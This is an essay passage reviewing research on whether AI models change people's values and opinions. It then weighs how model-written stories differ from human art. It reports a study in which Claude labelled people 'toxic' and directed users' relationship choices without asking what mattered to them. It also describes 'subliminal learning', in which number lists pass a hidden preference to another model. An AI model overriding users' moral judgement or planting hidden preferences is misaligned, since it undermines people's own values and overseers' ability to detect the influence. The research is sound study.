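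The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, but ratings tend to move that way even without persuasion, because an unusually high or low rating is partly chance and the next one is usually less extreme. To check for this, the researchers looked at scenes with similarly high or low first ratings that the chatbot had not discussed. Those ratings had not changed significantly straight after the chat, which is good evidence that the immediate effect was more than chance. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings among them also fell. The paper does not compare the whole change, from first rating to last, in the discussed scenes with the change in these matched scenes, so it is unclear how much of the two-week effect would have happened anyway. Thinking about a scene for five minutes might also soften an extreme judgement, and the chats about pets gave participants no such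 opportunity.

Despite its title, the study measured moral judgements about eight acts. Participants rated the same scenes each time, so the study did not test whether they would also judge other cases of favouritism more harshly, as someone who had come to care more about fairness presumably would. Their views on how much punishment each person deserved changed much less consistently than their moral judgements.

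The study still shows that the model's influence did not depend on holding the view it argued for, whatever values it may have. The same model argued for strictness about one scene and leniency about the next, depending only on a number the participant had entered.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied broader moral leanings. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarian principles, which hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results. In their first study, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before answering, and two weeks after that they answered alone again.

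In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a larger benefit. In the other ten, a similar act would bring too little benefit to justify it, so both theories reject it. Let *I* be the share of the first ten in which a person rejects the harm, and *C* the share of the second ten. The scoring method, which comes from the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski, gives each person two scores:

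- utilitarian score *U* = *C* − *I*
- deontological score *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects the harm in five of the first ten dilemmas and nine of the second ten has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. *U* measures how much the benefits sway them, and *D* measures how often they reject harm when the benefits don't decide their answer.

Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other score about the same. On a standardised scale, the deontological group's deontological score (*D*) rose from −0.23 to 0.60, and the utilitarian group's utilitarian score (*U*) rose from −0.24 to 0.60. Two weeks later, these scores had fallen to 0.37 and 0.44. Straight after the conversations, the difference between the groups was *d* = 0.90 on *D* and *d* = 0.98 on *U*. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

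This design is stronger than the Hong Kong one because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so any drift towards the middle should affect both groups alike. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may simply have remembered the answers they reached.

Their second study partly addresses this. Some of its 274 American participants answered the dilemmas without any chatbot. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised *D* by 0.77 standard deviations, and the utilitarian chatbot raised *U* by 0.67. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies on a seven-point scale. The rise in *D* was associated with lower agreement with ten of them, including abortion freedom (by 0.52 points) and mandatory vaccination (0.44). It was also associated with less support for restricting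 firearms and for torturing terrorists, so the change wasn't simply a move to the political left or right. Lyu and colleagues had predicted the lower agreement, reasoning that people more worried about doing wrong will avoid endorsing anything new. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind.

Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a change in values, because the leaning seems to have affected answers to questions outside the dilemmas. But the policy ratings were only opinions, and people gave them in the same session. The analysis also assumes that the leaning caused the opinions. The conversations might instead have changed both by making people more cautious in general.

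### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that suggested how people might continue their own sentences, rather than arguing with them. The researchers had set it to favour one side.

In the first experiment reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote unaided, another saw suggestions of about 24 words that they could accept by pressing tab, and the third read the model's arguments as a list before writing. People who were shown the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the information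 in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggested words. But these users chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the unaided writers from the start.

The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the tool moved towards the position its suggestions favoured, while unaided writers did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it straight afterwards, did not reduce the effect. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

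These experiments measured opinions shortly after people had formed or restated them. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A writer could accept that legal point and oppose the death penalty without caring more about cruelty.

### Influence nobody asked for

Most people who use a model aren't trying to change anyone's mind. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked only to write as a historian and teacher. Two other groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberate liberal or conservative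 slant. Everyone then gave opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

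All the summaries were factually accurate, so Shu and colleagues attribute the differences to framing, as with the two accounts of Colin's dismissal, which favoured different people. The default summaries had a small effect, which was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasise, so the result shows that the two sources differ, not that Wikipedia is neutral. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* quotes a comment that the effects are modest but could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts. The experiment tested only one sitting, so it can't show whether the effects compound.

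Models also change what people write to one another. In the Oxford and Potsdam study *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. Separate programs scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit. The models tilted the posts in largely similar directions. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) mentions tilts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

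The opinions that models gave when asked directly only moderately predicted the tilts in their edits, with a correlation of 0.41. For example, models gave favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model of how opinions spread and did not ask people whether reading the posts had changed their minds. At each step in the model, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of their starting opinion (weight λ) and the average opinion of the posts they see (weight 1 − λ). The AI tool changes a post with opinion *x* into one with opinion *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, where ν is the opinion the tool pulls towards. A smaller *m* means a stronger pull.

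Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.2, *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53. Readers then move slightly, write slightly more favourable posts, and the tool edits those too. Opinions stop moving when

*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.8),

which gives about 0.59. People end up almost three times as far from 0.5 as the single edit moved the post. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the tool to an "invisible neighbor" who never changes their mind. The calculation shows how small tilts could add up, but it assumes that readers respond to an edited post as they would to any other.

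Unintended influence can still depend on a decision someone made. When the researchers tested a feature on X that uses the model Grok to explain posts, its explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline that X had given the model.

### What users hand over in real conversations

For the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define values as lasting principles that guide how a person judges many situations, which is close to the sense that matters here. They looked for conversations in which users left moral judgements to Claude, because Claude's values might then override the users' own.

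About 8 percent of conversations with Claude about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In some conversations, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user. In the severe cases, which made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, users systematically relied on Claude for moral judgements, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

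The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and actions that went against the user's values in 0.018 percent. Some users, for example, regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me". They detected no cases of distorted value judgements.

That finding is weak evidence that Claude doesn't change people's values. The method relies on remarks such as expressions of regret, and someone who had sincerely adopted a new value would have no reason to regret it. A single conversation also can't show what a person cared about the month before, and the study can't distinguish people whom Claude influenced from people who arrived wanting someone else to decide.

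### Telling readers where a text came from

If a text influences people because they think somebody meant it, telling them a machine wrote it should weaken its influence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-generated message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers varied only the label, which named an expert AI model or a human policy expert as the author, or gave no author.

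On average, the messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw a label naming an author, 92 percent believed it. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant. The effect was almost the same with the AI label as with no label.

The study had enough participants to detect a difference of about three points, so its results are compatible with an AI label removing more than a quarter of the effect seen with a human label. When the researchers excluded people who did not believe their label, the estimated reduction rose to 1.82 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Older participants also responded less to the AI label than to the human one. Still, the experiment shows that most of the influence remains when text is labeled as AI-generated.

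This may not hold for values. Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies and used factual arguments, and a fact about importing medicines is just as useful if the writer doesn't care about patients. A plea for honesty might lose more of its persuasive effect if readers learned that nobody meant it.

Other studies have found that readers respond differently depending on whether they think a message came from an AI or a human. In one experiment described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI. But people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its position. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, point out that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their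 attitudes. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human.

In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Such a label is a stronger reason to doubt an image than to doubt an argument, because a photograph is evidence that something happened only if a camera took it, and a good argument is still good if a machine wrote it.

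Readers' beliefs about a model's leanings also affect how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as one about rent control. Without a warning, their agreement fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 among those who first read a strong warning that the model was biased against their party. These people argued back more, which may explain why this warning had some effect while the warnings about the writing tool had none, since an autocomplete tool offers people words to use as their own rather than claims to dispute.

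### How the influence might work

Some of the influence probably comes from ordinary arguments and information. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* reports that conversations persuaded people more than one-way messages did, and that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Someone who changes an opinion because of a new claim, true or false, may still hold the same values.

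Lyu and colleagues suggest that people resist moral persuasion when they suspect a hidden agenda, and that they may be less wary of a chatbot because it seems to have none. If so, appearing to hold no values would make a chatbot more persuasive. But they also suggest that people may dismiss moral views from something they think can't feel, which would make it less persuasive. Their experiments show that the chatbots persuaded people, but not how either belief affected the result.

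The writing experiments suggest that people may also persuade themselves. For example, someone who cares little about honesty might come to value it more after writing an essay praising it with an AI tool's help.

- **Cognitive dissonance.** She notices that the essay conflicts with her view, finds this uncomfortable, and changes the view to match.
- **Self-perception.** She has no firm view, so she works out what she thinks from what she has written.
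- **Biased scanning.** Writing in favour of honesty brings reasons for it to mind, and those reasons come to her more easily when someone asks for her opinion.

The experiments could not show which explanation is right. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits biased scanning best, because a suggestion can bring a reason to mind even if the writer rejects the wording. But the suggestions may also have changed what these people wrote in their own words.

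Plato described a similar effect when he warned that imitations kept up from youth become second nature, though he had years of practice in mind and the participants wrote only one short essay. In each of the three explanations, the writer's own thinking produces the change, so the change doesn't require the tool to value honesty.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Text can even pass on a preference without conveying it, at least between language models. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*:

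1. They instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers.
2. They filtered the lists so that only numbers in the expected format remained.
3. They trained a second copy of the original model on these lists.
4. They asked the second copy to name its favourite animal. It chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent before the training.

The lists induced a preference for owls even though they didn't mention owls and no reader could recognise the preference in them. This result doesn't show that a system can pass on a preference it lacks, because the first model did favour owls, at least in the role its instructions gave it.

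The effect generally failed when the two models had different starting points, and human readers don't share a starting point with a model. Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. Suppose two models start with identical internal numbers, and training moves the first by a small step *a*. If the second then takes a small training step *b* towards imitating the first model's output on any subject, the product *a* · *b* cannot be negative. This means *b* can't point away from *a*, so imitating the first model's output tends to pull the second towards its other traits too.

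A person doesn't start with a copy of a model's parameters, and reading lists of numbers doesn't train the brain to produce similar ones. Even a language model did not pick up the preference when the researchers put the lists in its prompt instead of training it on them. Human reading is more like prompting than training, so the experiment gives no reason to think that people pick up hidden preferences from a model's stories.

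### The missing comparison

None of the studies of human readers and users establishes a lasting change in values.

| Study | What it measured | Last measurement | Cases beyond those discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements of eight acts | Two weeks later | No |
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | Moral leanings in 20 dilemmas | Two weeks later | No |
| Lyu and colleagues, second study | Moral leanings and policy opinions | Same session | Yes, 11 policies |
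| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions | Soon after writing | No |
| Shu and colleagues | Opinions | Soon after reading | Yes, related issues |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of handing over judgement | Within one conversation | Not applicable |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Opinions | Soon after reading | No |

The experiments relied on participants' reports of their own views, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. None put people in a situation where acting on a value meant giving something up. They also used arguments, summaries and suggestions instead of stories. The experiments on children's honesty did use stories and observe behaviour, but people wrote those stories, and the researchers checked the effect within minutes.

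No study compares the same text from a source that holds a value and a source that doesn't, but some compare texts by people with texts by models. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), 24.4 percent of people who read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. Bai and colleagues found that messages by models and by ordinary people were about equally effective across three experiments with 4,829 participants. In both studies, however, the human and model texts were worded differently, and the human writers, especially the propagandists, may not have believed what they wrote.

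Gallegos and colleagues kept the wording the same, but a model had written every message, and the labels described the author's expertise, not the author's values. In a better experiment, researchers would give everyone the shopkeeper story, but tell some readers that the author is known for honesty, others that the author thinks honest people are fools, and others that a language model wrote it. Months later, a shop could give each reader too much change, and the researchers could count how many returned it.

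That experiment would test how readers' beliefs about the author affect them. If two groups read the same words and believe the same things about their source, the author's real values can't affect the groups differently. Those values could still change what the author writes. A novelist who cares about honesty might notice that the shopkeeper is tempted to keep the note, while a cynic or a model might leave the temptation out. To test this, researchers would need to give readers many different stories from all three kinds of author, without labels, and measure whether the sincere authors' stories changed readers more.

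## Where the comparison with human-made art fails

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang would expect a novelist's shopkeeper story to be better than a model's. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he describes art as the result of a great many choices and as communication between an artist and an audience, and he thinks a model's text is neither.

### Choices and communication

Chiang argues that someone who writes a ten-thousand-word story makes about ten thousand choices, though not all of them consciously. Someone who gives a model a hundred-word prompt makes only about a hundred, so the program has to fill in for the other 99 percent. He says it can either average what other writers have done, which is bland, or imitate one writer, which is derivative.

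Chiang doesn't object to machines as such. Photography could at first seem like just pressing a button, and it took time for people to see how much a photographer decides. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at 20 for an exhibition, and Chiang accepts that someone with very fine control over such a program could deserve to be called an artist. He finds an equivalent for novels harder to imagine. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), an interview that followed his talk there, he says that a writer's medium is sentences and that he can't picture a technology that gives more control over them.

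A haiku contains fewer choices than a long prompt, so the number of choices a person makes can't be what matters, but the proportion might be. The user who asked for a short story about an honest shopkeeper chose very little of its wording but did choose honesty as its theme. Chiang argues that small choices matter as much as large ones. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with an equivalent one and keep it as entertaining. The two accounts of Colin's dismissal suggest that he is right about values too, because "confessed" and "told her the truth" favour different people. If a user picks only the theme, the model's wording determines whether honesty looks easy, slightly foolish or like a sacrifice.

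A model also selects every word from many candidates, but Chiang denies that these selections are choices because, he argues, language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone, whereas a dog can communicate such happiness without words. He compares readers who sense a feeling behind the model's words to birds that mistake the spots on a butterfly's wings for a predator's eyes.

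Chiang's argument is strongest for personal messages. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran an advertisement in which a father uses its Gemini model to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete, and withdrew it after viewers objected. The girl's own letter would probably have resembled countless others, but Chiang says it would have been significant because it was heartfelt. He is right, because people send fan letters to express what they feel. But a story can convey a value without expressing its writer's feelings, as the cynic's story conveys a regard for honesty that he lacks. Chiang's argument therefore explains why people care who wrote a letter or an apology, but it doesn't show that a model's story can't convey a value.

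### The sunset

*LLMs and Literature*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, responds to Chiang with the example of a sunset over a lake, which can move people even though nobody intended it. The blogger asks why beauty in text should need an intention behind it if beauty in nature does not. The blogger's working definition of good writing is writing that makes readers think or feel, and the post argues that it would be odd to deny literary value to a text that reliably does this just because of how it was produced.

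The blogger also disputes the claim that models only average. A generic prompt does produce a generic essay. But when the blogger asked for a story about a vacuum cleaner that becomes conscious, mixing the styles of Thomas Pynchon, Harlan Ellison and H. P. Lovecraft, the model opened with a "soft electrical throat-clearing" from the hall closet. Chiang could call this derivative, but it is hardly the average of other people's stories about vacuum cleaners.

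One commenter accepted that literary value doesn't require an author's intention but objected to the sunset comparison, arguing that a sunset is neutral, whereas training gives a model leanings about what to emphasise, what to treat as settled and how firmly to commit. The commenter, who works on AI alignment, reported that different models prioritised different things in the same moral scenarios. The blogger conceded the point. The commenter offered no data, but Kirgis's finding that models from the same company judge wrongs in similar ways supports the claim.

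The sunset example shows that something can move people, and perhaps change what they care about, without anyone intending it. It can't show that a text conveys a value, because a sunset doesn't favour one thing over another. A reader can misread the shopkeeper story in a way that nobody can misread a sunset or an inkblot. The commenter's correction therefore undermines the analogy but supports the blogger's larger case, because it describes text that favours some things over others without an author who means it to.

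It helps Chiang less, because a leaning isn't an intention to communicate. A clock that always runs five minutes fast has a consistent leaning but no intention to make anyone hurry.

### Rules, agency and the person with the prompt

An older objection to the idea that computers can be creative is that they only follow rules. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) rejects this objection because artists can also create by following rules, as the composer of a fugue does. But Thomson-Jones holds that following rules is creative only when an agent does it. The rules of generative AI model certain functions of agency but, on this view, cannot amount to agency.

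Whether that "cannot" holds depends on what agency is like. A computer model of a storm produces no rain, but a computer model of someone adding up a bill does add up the bill. Thomson-Jones is right if agency is like the storm, but if it is like addition, a good enough model of agency would itself be agency. Either way, the conclusion concerns creativity in making images, and a text can convey a value without being creative. For example, a parent who retells "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" word for word still conveys that lying is bad.

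Perhaps the person who writes the prompt is the artist. Cross's *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* begins with Jason Allen, who won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. Some philosophers compare such programs to cameras, but Cross replies that a photographer can know in advance what a lens filter will do, while nobody can know exactly which image a prompt will produce. Others compare them to studio assistants. The artist Jeff Koons, who has called himself the "idea person", has admitted to relying entirely on assistants to make his work. But assistants can disagree with Koons, and many philosophers deny that AI has that kind of autonomy.

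Both comparisons fail more seriously for values than for pictures. A pen has no leaning for or against Mrs Pell, and a human assistant who had one could explain it or drop it. A model can lean towards her even if nobody holds that preference.

Cross suggests another way to appreciate some of this art, which is to treat the artist's exploration of the system as the work and the images as a record of it. Sofia Crespo used an image generator to depict endangered species. Its picture of the Taurus gudgeon, a small Turkish fish, doesn't look like a fish because almost no pictures of the species exist online. The failure shows how little attention people pay to the animal.

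A writer could do something similar by asking a model for a hundred stories about overpaid shopkeepers and publishing all of them. If the shopkeeper returned the money in 98 of them, the collection might convey the writer's unease at such tidy goodness, even though each story on its own conveys that honesty is good. The writer would be communicating in just the way Chiang wants, but by selecting the stories rather than writing them.

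### What human art has already done

Much of what seems strange about machine-written text has a human precedent. Actors move audiences with grief they don't feel. A political ghostwriter can write a fine speech about loyalty while planning to join the other party. Cynical authors have always sold moral tales. Nobody knows who wrote *Beowulf*, but any careful reader can tell that the poem presents courage as admirable.

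Greeting cards are an even closer precedent. Chiang points out that people who send them know the recipient will realise that somebody else wrote the words. The writer was not thinking of this recipient and may have been in a bad mood, but the card still conveys the concern of the sender who chose it.

As with the creationist teacher and the hypocritical father, though, someone else may supply what the writer lacks. The politician puts her name to the speech on loyalty, and the sender of the card cares about the leg. A model's story can lack a sincere writer, a known life behind it and anyone who stands by it, all at once. Each of these absences is familiar in human art, but the combination is unusual.

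### No life behind the work

Another commenter on *LLMs and Literature* brought up Sylvia Plath, who killed herself a month after her only novel, *The Bell Jar*, came out in Britain. Readers who know this read the heroine's depression differently. The commenter thinks a model's fiction will always seem flatter because nobody struggled to write it. Chiang similarly says a work is new because it comes from one person's life, even if others have said the same thing before.

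*The Bell Jar* also supports the other side. Plath published it under the name Victoria Lucas, so most of its first readers knew nothing about the author, but they could still understand the heroine's despair. What people later learned about Plath added to a novel that was already effective.

A writer's life can also be evidence for the values in her work. If a woman lost her job for telling the truth and then wrote a story praising honesty, her readers would learn that at least one person had suffered for being honest and still recommended it. A model can invent a shopkeeper who loses a great deal by being honest, but the model itself has lost nothing. Plenty of human fiction lacks this backing too, since most novelists who praise courage have never faced gunfire.

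The model learned from the writing of many people who suffered for telling the truth, which may make its story more realistic. But readers can't find out whose experience a particular scene draws on, or whether that person came to regret being honest. This is a good reason to be more cautious about how a model portrays the harm that honesty can bring, but it doesn't affect whether the story favours honesty.

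### Leanings that a company chose

A novelist didn't choose her starting values either. In The Lamp's *Ghosts and Dolls*, the theologian Paul Griffiths similarly points out that people also receive their words from others, follow grammatical rules they did not make and write in response to what they have read. Patrons, editors and censors have long influenced what art could favour.

But a novelist can examine her upbringing and reject it. A company can train its model to write text that favours what the company chooses, and later retrain it, which changes every user's stories at once. Users may not notice. The commenter who objected to the sunset was most interested in the values a text carries "that you didn't put there via the prompt". For example, a single guideline tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion, and readers had no reason to suspect it.

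To their credit, some of the companies publish the standards they train their models towards, whereas a novelist's parents publish no such account of the values they tried to teach. A reader who has seen a company's document can allow for the leanings it describes, but it won't cover those the model picked up from its corpus without anyone choosing them.

Commissioned art is the closest human parallel. A visitor who admires a painting of a saint above an altar can guess that the church paid for it and had a purpose in doing so. Someone who asks a model for a bedtime story about sharing is much less likely to think about who decided how the model should treat the subject. This is a difference of degree, and better disclosure would reduce it.

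### A story written for one reader

A model can use information about each reader to write them a new story, whereas everyone who buys a novel gets the same words. The commenter who mentioned Plath expects people to ask for novels that suit their "proclivities, ambitions, etc."

Parents have long adapted bedtime stories in this way, for example by telling a child who is afraid of dogs about a gentle dog. Adapting a story can also help it convey a value. A nurse may see why honesty matters more quickly from a story about a mistake with a patient's medicine than from one about a lamp.

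But a parent sometimes tells a story the child wouldn't have picked. *What Makes Creation Human?* distinguishes predicting what someone has liked from responding to the reasons they have now. A system may have learned that a painter used to like blue without understanding why she has reason to use it in this picture. If it keeps supplying what she usually prefers, it leaves her less room to change direction. The same could happen to readers. Someone who enjoys stories about shrewd people succeeding might get one about a shopkeeper who keeps the note and never regrets it. The story would convey, and perhaps strengthen, a value the reader already held, but it would give the reader little reason to question it.

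Adaptation also makes criticism harder. If a published novel makes cruelty look amusing, a reviewer can say so, and other readers can check the passage and disagree. Nobody reviews a story that one person read once on a phone. Nobody reviews a parent's bedtime story either, but a single AI system can tell stories to millions of children.

### One source for millions of readers

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts for a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they found that language models make people's writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, describes three studies using seven datasets from different fields. When models polished or rewrote texts, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the dataset and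 the model.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so these figures mean a text's typical distance from average complexity shrank by about 11 to 29 percent. That is a large change for a tool people use to tidy their prose. Sourati and colleagues warn that the change could hide clues to a writer's identity, personality and mental health.

The study is good evidence that styles converge, but it doesn't show that values do. The core content of the texts survived, and a writer can endorse cruelty in plain sentences as easily as in complicated ones. Still, style and moral attitude overlap, because much of a text's attitude depends on the choice between similar words. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that relying on the same few models standardises thinking as well as expression. To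 confirm this for values, researchers would have to measure what people care about before and after years of using these models.

Scripture, school readers and television serials have all put the same values in front of millions of people, but viewers of a serial know that they have watched the same programme. Suppose ten friends write to Colin, and each says that Mrs Pell was right to dismiss him. If they made up their minds separately, he has ten independent opinions. If they all used the same model to improve their letters, and it shifted each letter towards Mrs Pell's side, he has fewer than ten and can't tell how many. This is a realistic worry, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that nine models introduced similar tilts when they edited social media posts. Of all the proposed differences from human art, this one has the least precedent, because a single source is rarely mistaken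 for many independent people.

Griffiths expects models to add variety to literature. Models are trained on more text than any person has read, and they learn from it differently, so he thinks their writing may show people uses of language they would never have thought of. He compares this to hearing a gamelan orchestra for the first time after a lifetime of European music.

So far there is more evidence of sameness, though this may change. One commenter on *LLMs and Literature* argued that post-training teaches models to make safe choices at every level, from spelling to plot, so a clever prompt keeps the output original for only a few times the prompt's own length. The commenter then had a newer model write a 9,500-word fantasy romance about a woman who is part cat, and thought it better than most amateur fan fiction. But one of the woman's admirers had "ink-stained fingers", a detail other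 models had regularly given such characters when the commenter made similar requests.

### Nobody who answers for it

If a novelist makes theft look charming, readers can ask her why. She may defend the book, admit she got it wrong, or lose readers over it. A model's story, like its advice, may have nobody to answer for it.

The image Jason Allen generated with Midjourney has no legally recognised author, even though he was closely involved in making it. Allen says he spent hours refining his prompt, but the US Copyright Office refused to register his picture in 2023 because his only contribution to the Midjourney image was the text that produced it. The Office didn't name Midjourney as the author either.

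In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao treats authorship as a matter of who is accountable for a work. The person's own reasons must shape the work as it develops, and the person must be able to reconsider them and steer the system away from its defaults. Entering many prompts and choosing the final version aren't enough. A user could meet this standard by rejecting four drafts because the shopkeeper seems smug, realising that she wants him to be tempted, and having the scene rewritten. She can then explain why the story treats honesty as it does. A user who publishes the first draft can't, though he can explain why he published it.

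Anonymous and dead authors can't answer for their work either. Griffiths adds that living people run out of answers sooner than most suppose, as when a three-year-old keeps asking what they meant. Much fluent speech also involves no deliberation. And a model can produce an explanation when asked.

Besides explanations, readers want an author they can hold to the values in her book. If a novelist who praises honesty turns out to have cheated her publisher, readers can call her a hypocrite, and the accusation may hurt her. Accusing a model of hypocrisy makes sense only if it has values to betray. The user or company that publishes a model's story can take responsibility for it, which addresses most practical complaints but doesn't give readers such an author.

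### Whether readers care who wrote it

Readers seem to enjoy AI-generated stories but prefer to think that people wrote them. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found both in a 2026 study of 2,587 adults. In the first of three experiments, 1,682 of them each read one of six short stories, three written by professional authors for literary magazines and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader whether a person or an AI had written the story, but sometimes lied.

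Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that readers, on average, rated ChatGPT's stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement. They also gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human-written, whoever had written them. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua quotes Weisberg as saying that readers gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's stories when they thought a person had written them.

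The other 905 participants read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. The Greek site LiFO reports that about 40 percent guessed correctly in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. Familiarity with literature made little difference, but people who knew AI systems well did slightly better.

In 2024, Chiang called the fiction models wrote "terrible". These readers disagreed, although six stories are too few for a general ranking. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's stories won partly because they were easier to read and had clearer themes. A clear theme helps readers recognise which values a story presents favourably, though it doesn't make the story good literature.

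People can also wrongly suspect a human author of using AI. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* mentions that online readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using it. A detection program's results supported the accusations, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

The bias against writing labeled as AI-generated is well established. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who judged creative writing more harshly when they believed AI had produced it. The best explanation the researchers found was that the writing seemed less authentic. Participants were just as harsh when told that a person had written the story using AI as a tool.

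People's behaviour doesn't always match these ratings. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. They gave the first half to 654 people, told some that AI had written it and the rest that Brown had, and then asked how much money and time they would give up to read the ending. Readers who were told that AI had written the story rated it lower, but they were willing to give up as much to finish it as the other readers were. People's desire to know how a story ends may have little to do with whether they respect its author.

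Empathy is different because a sympathetic message suggests that somebody cares. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues gave participants supportive replies written by a model and attributed them to either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had sent them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about participants and sharing their feelings. Participants who suspected that a supposedly human reply had involved AI also felt less supported by it.

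### A real difference or a prejudice

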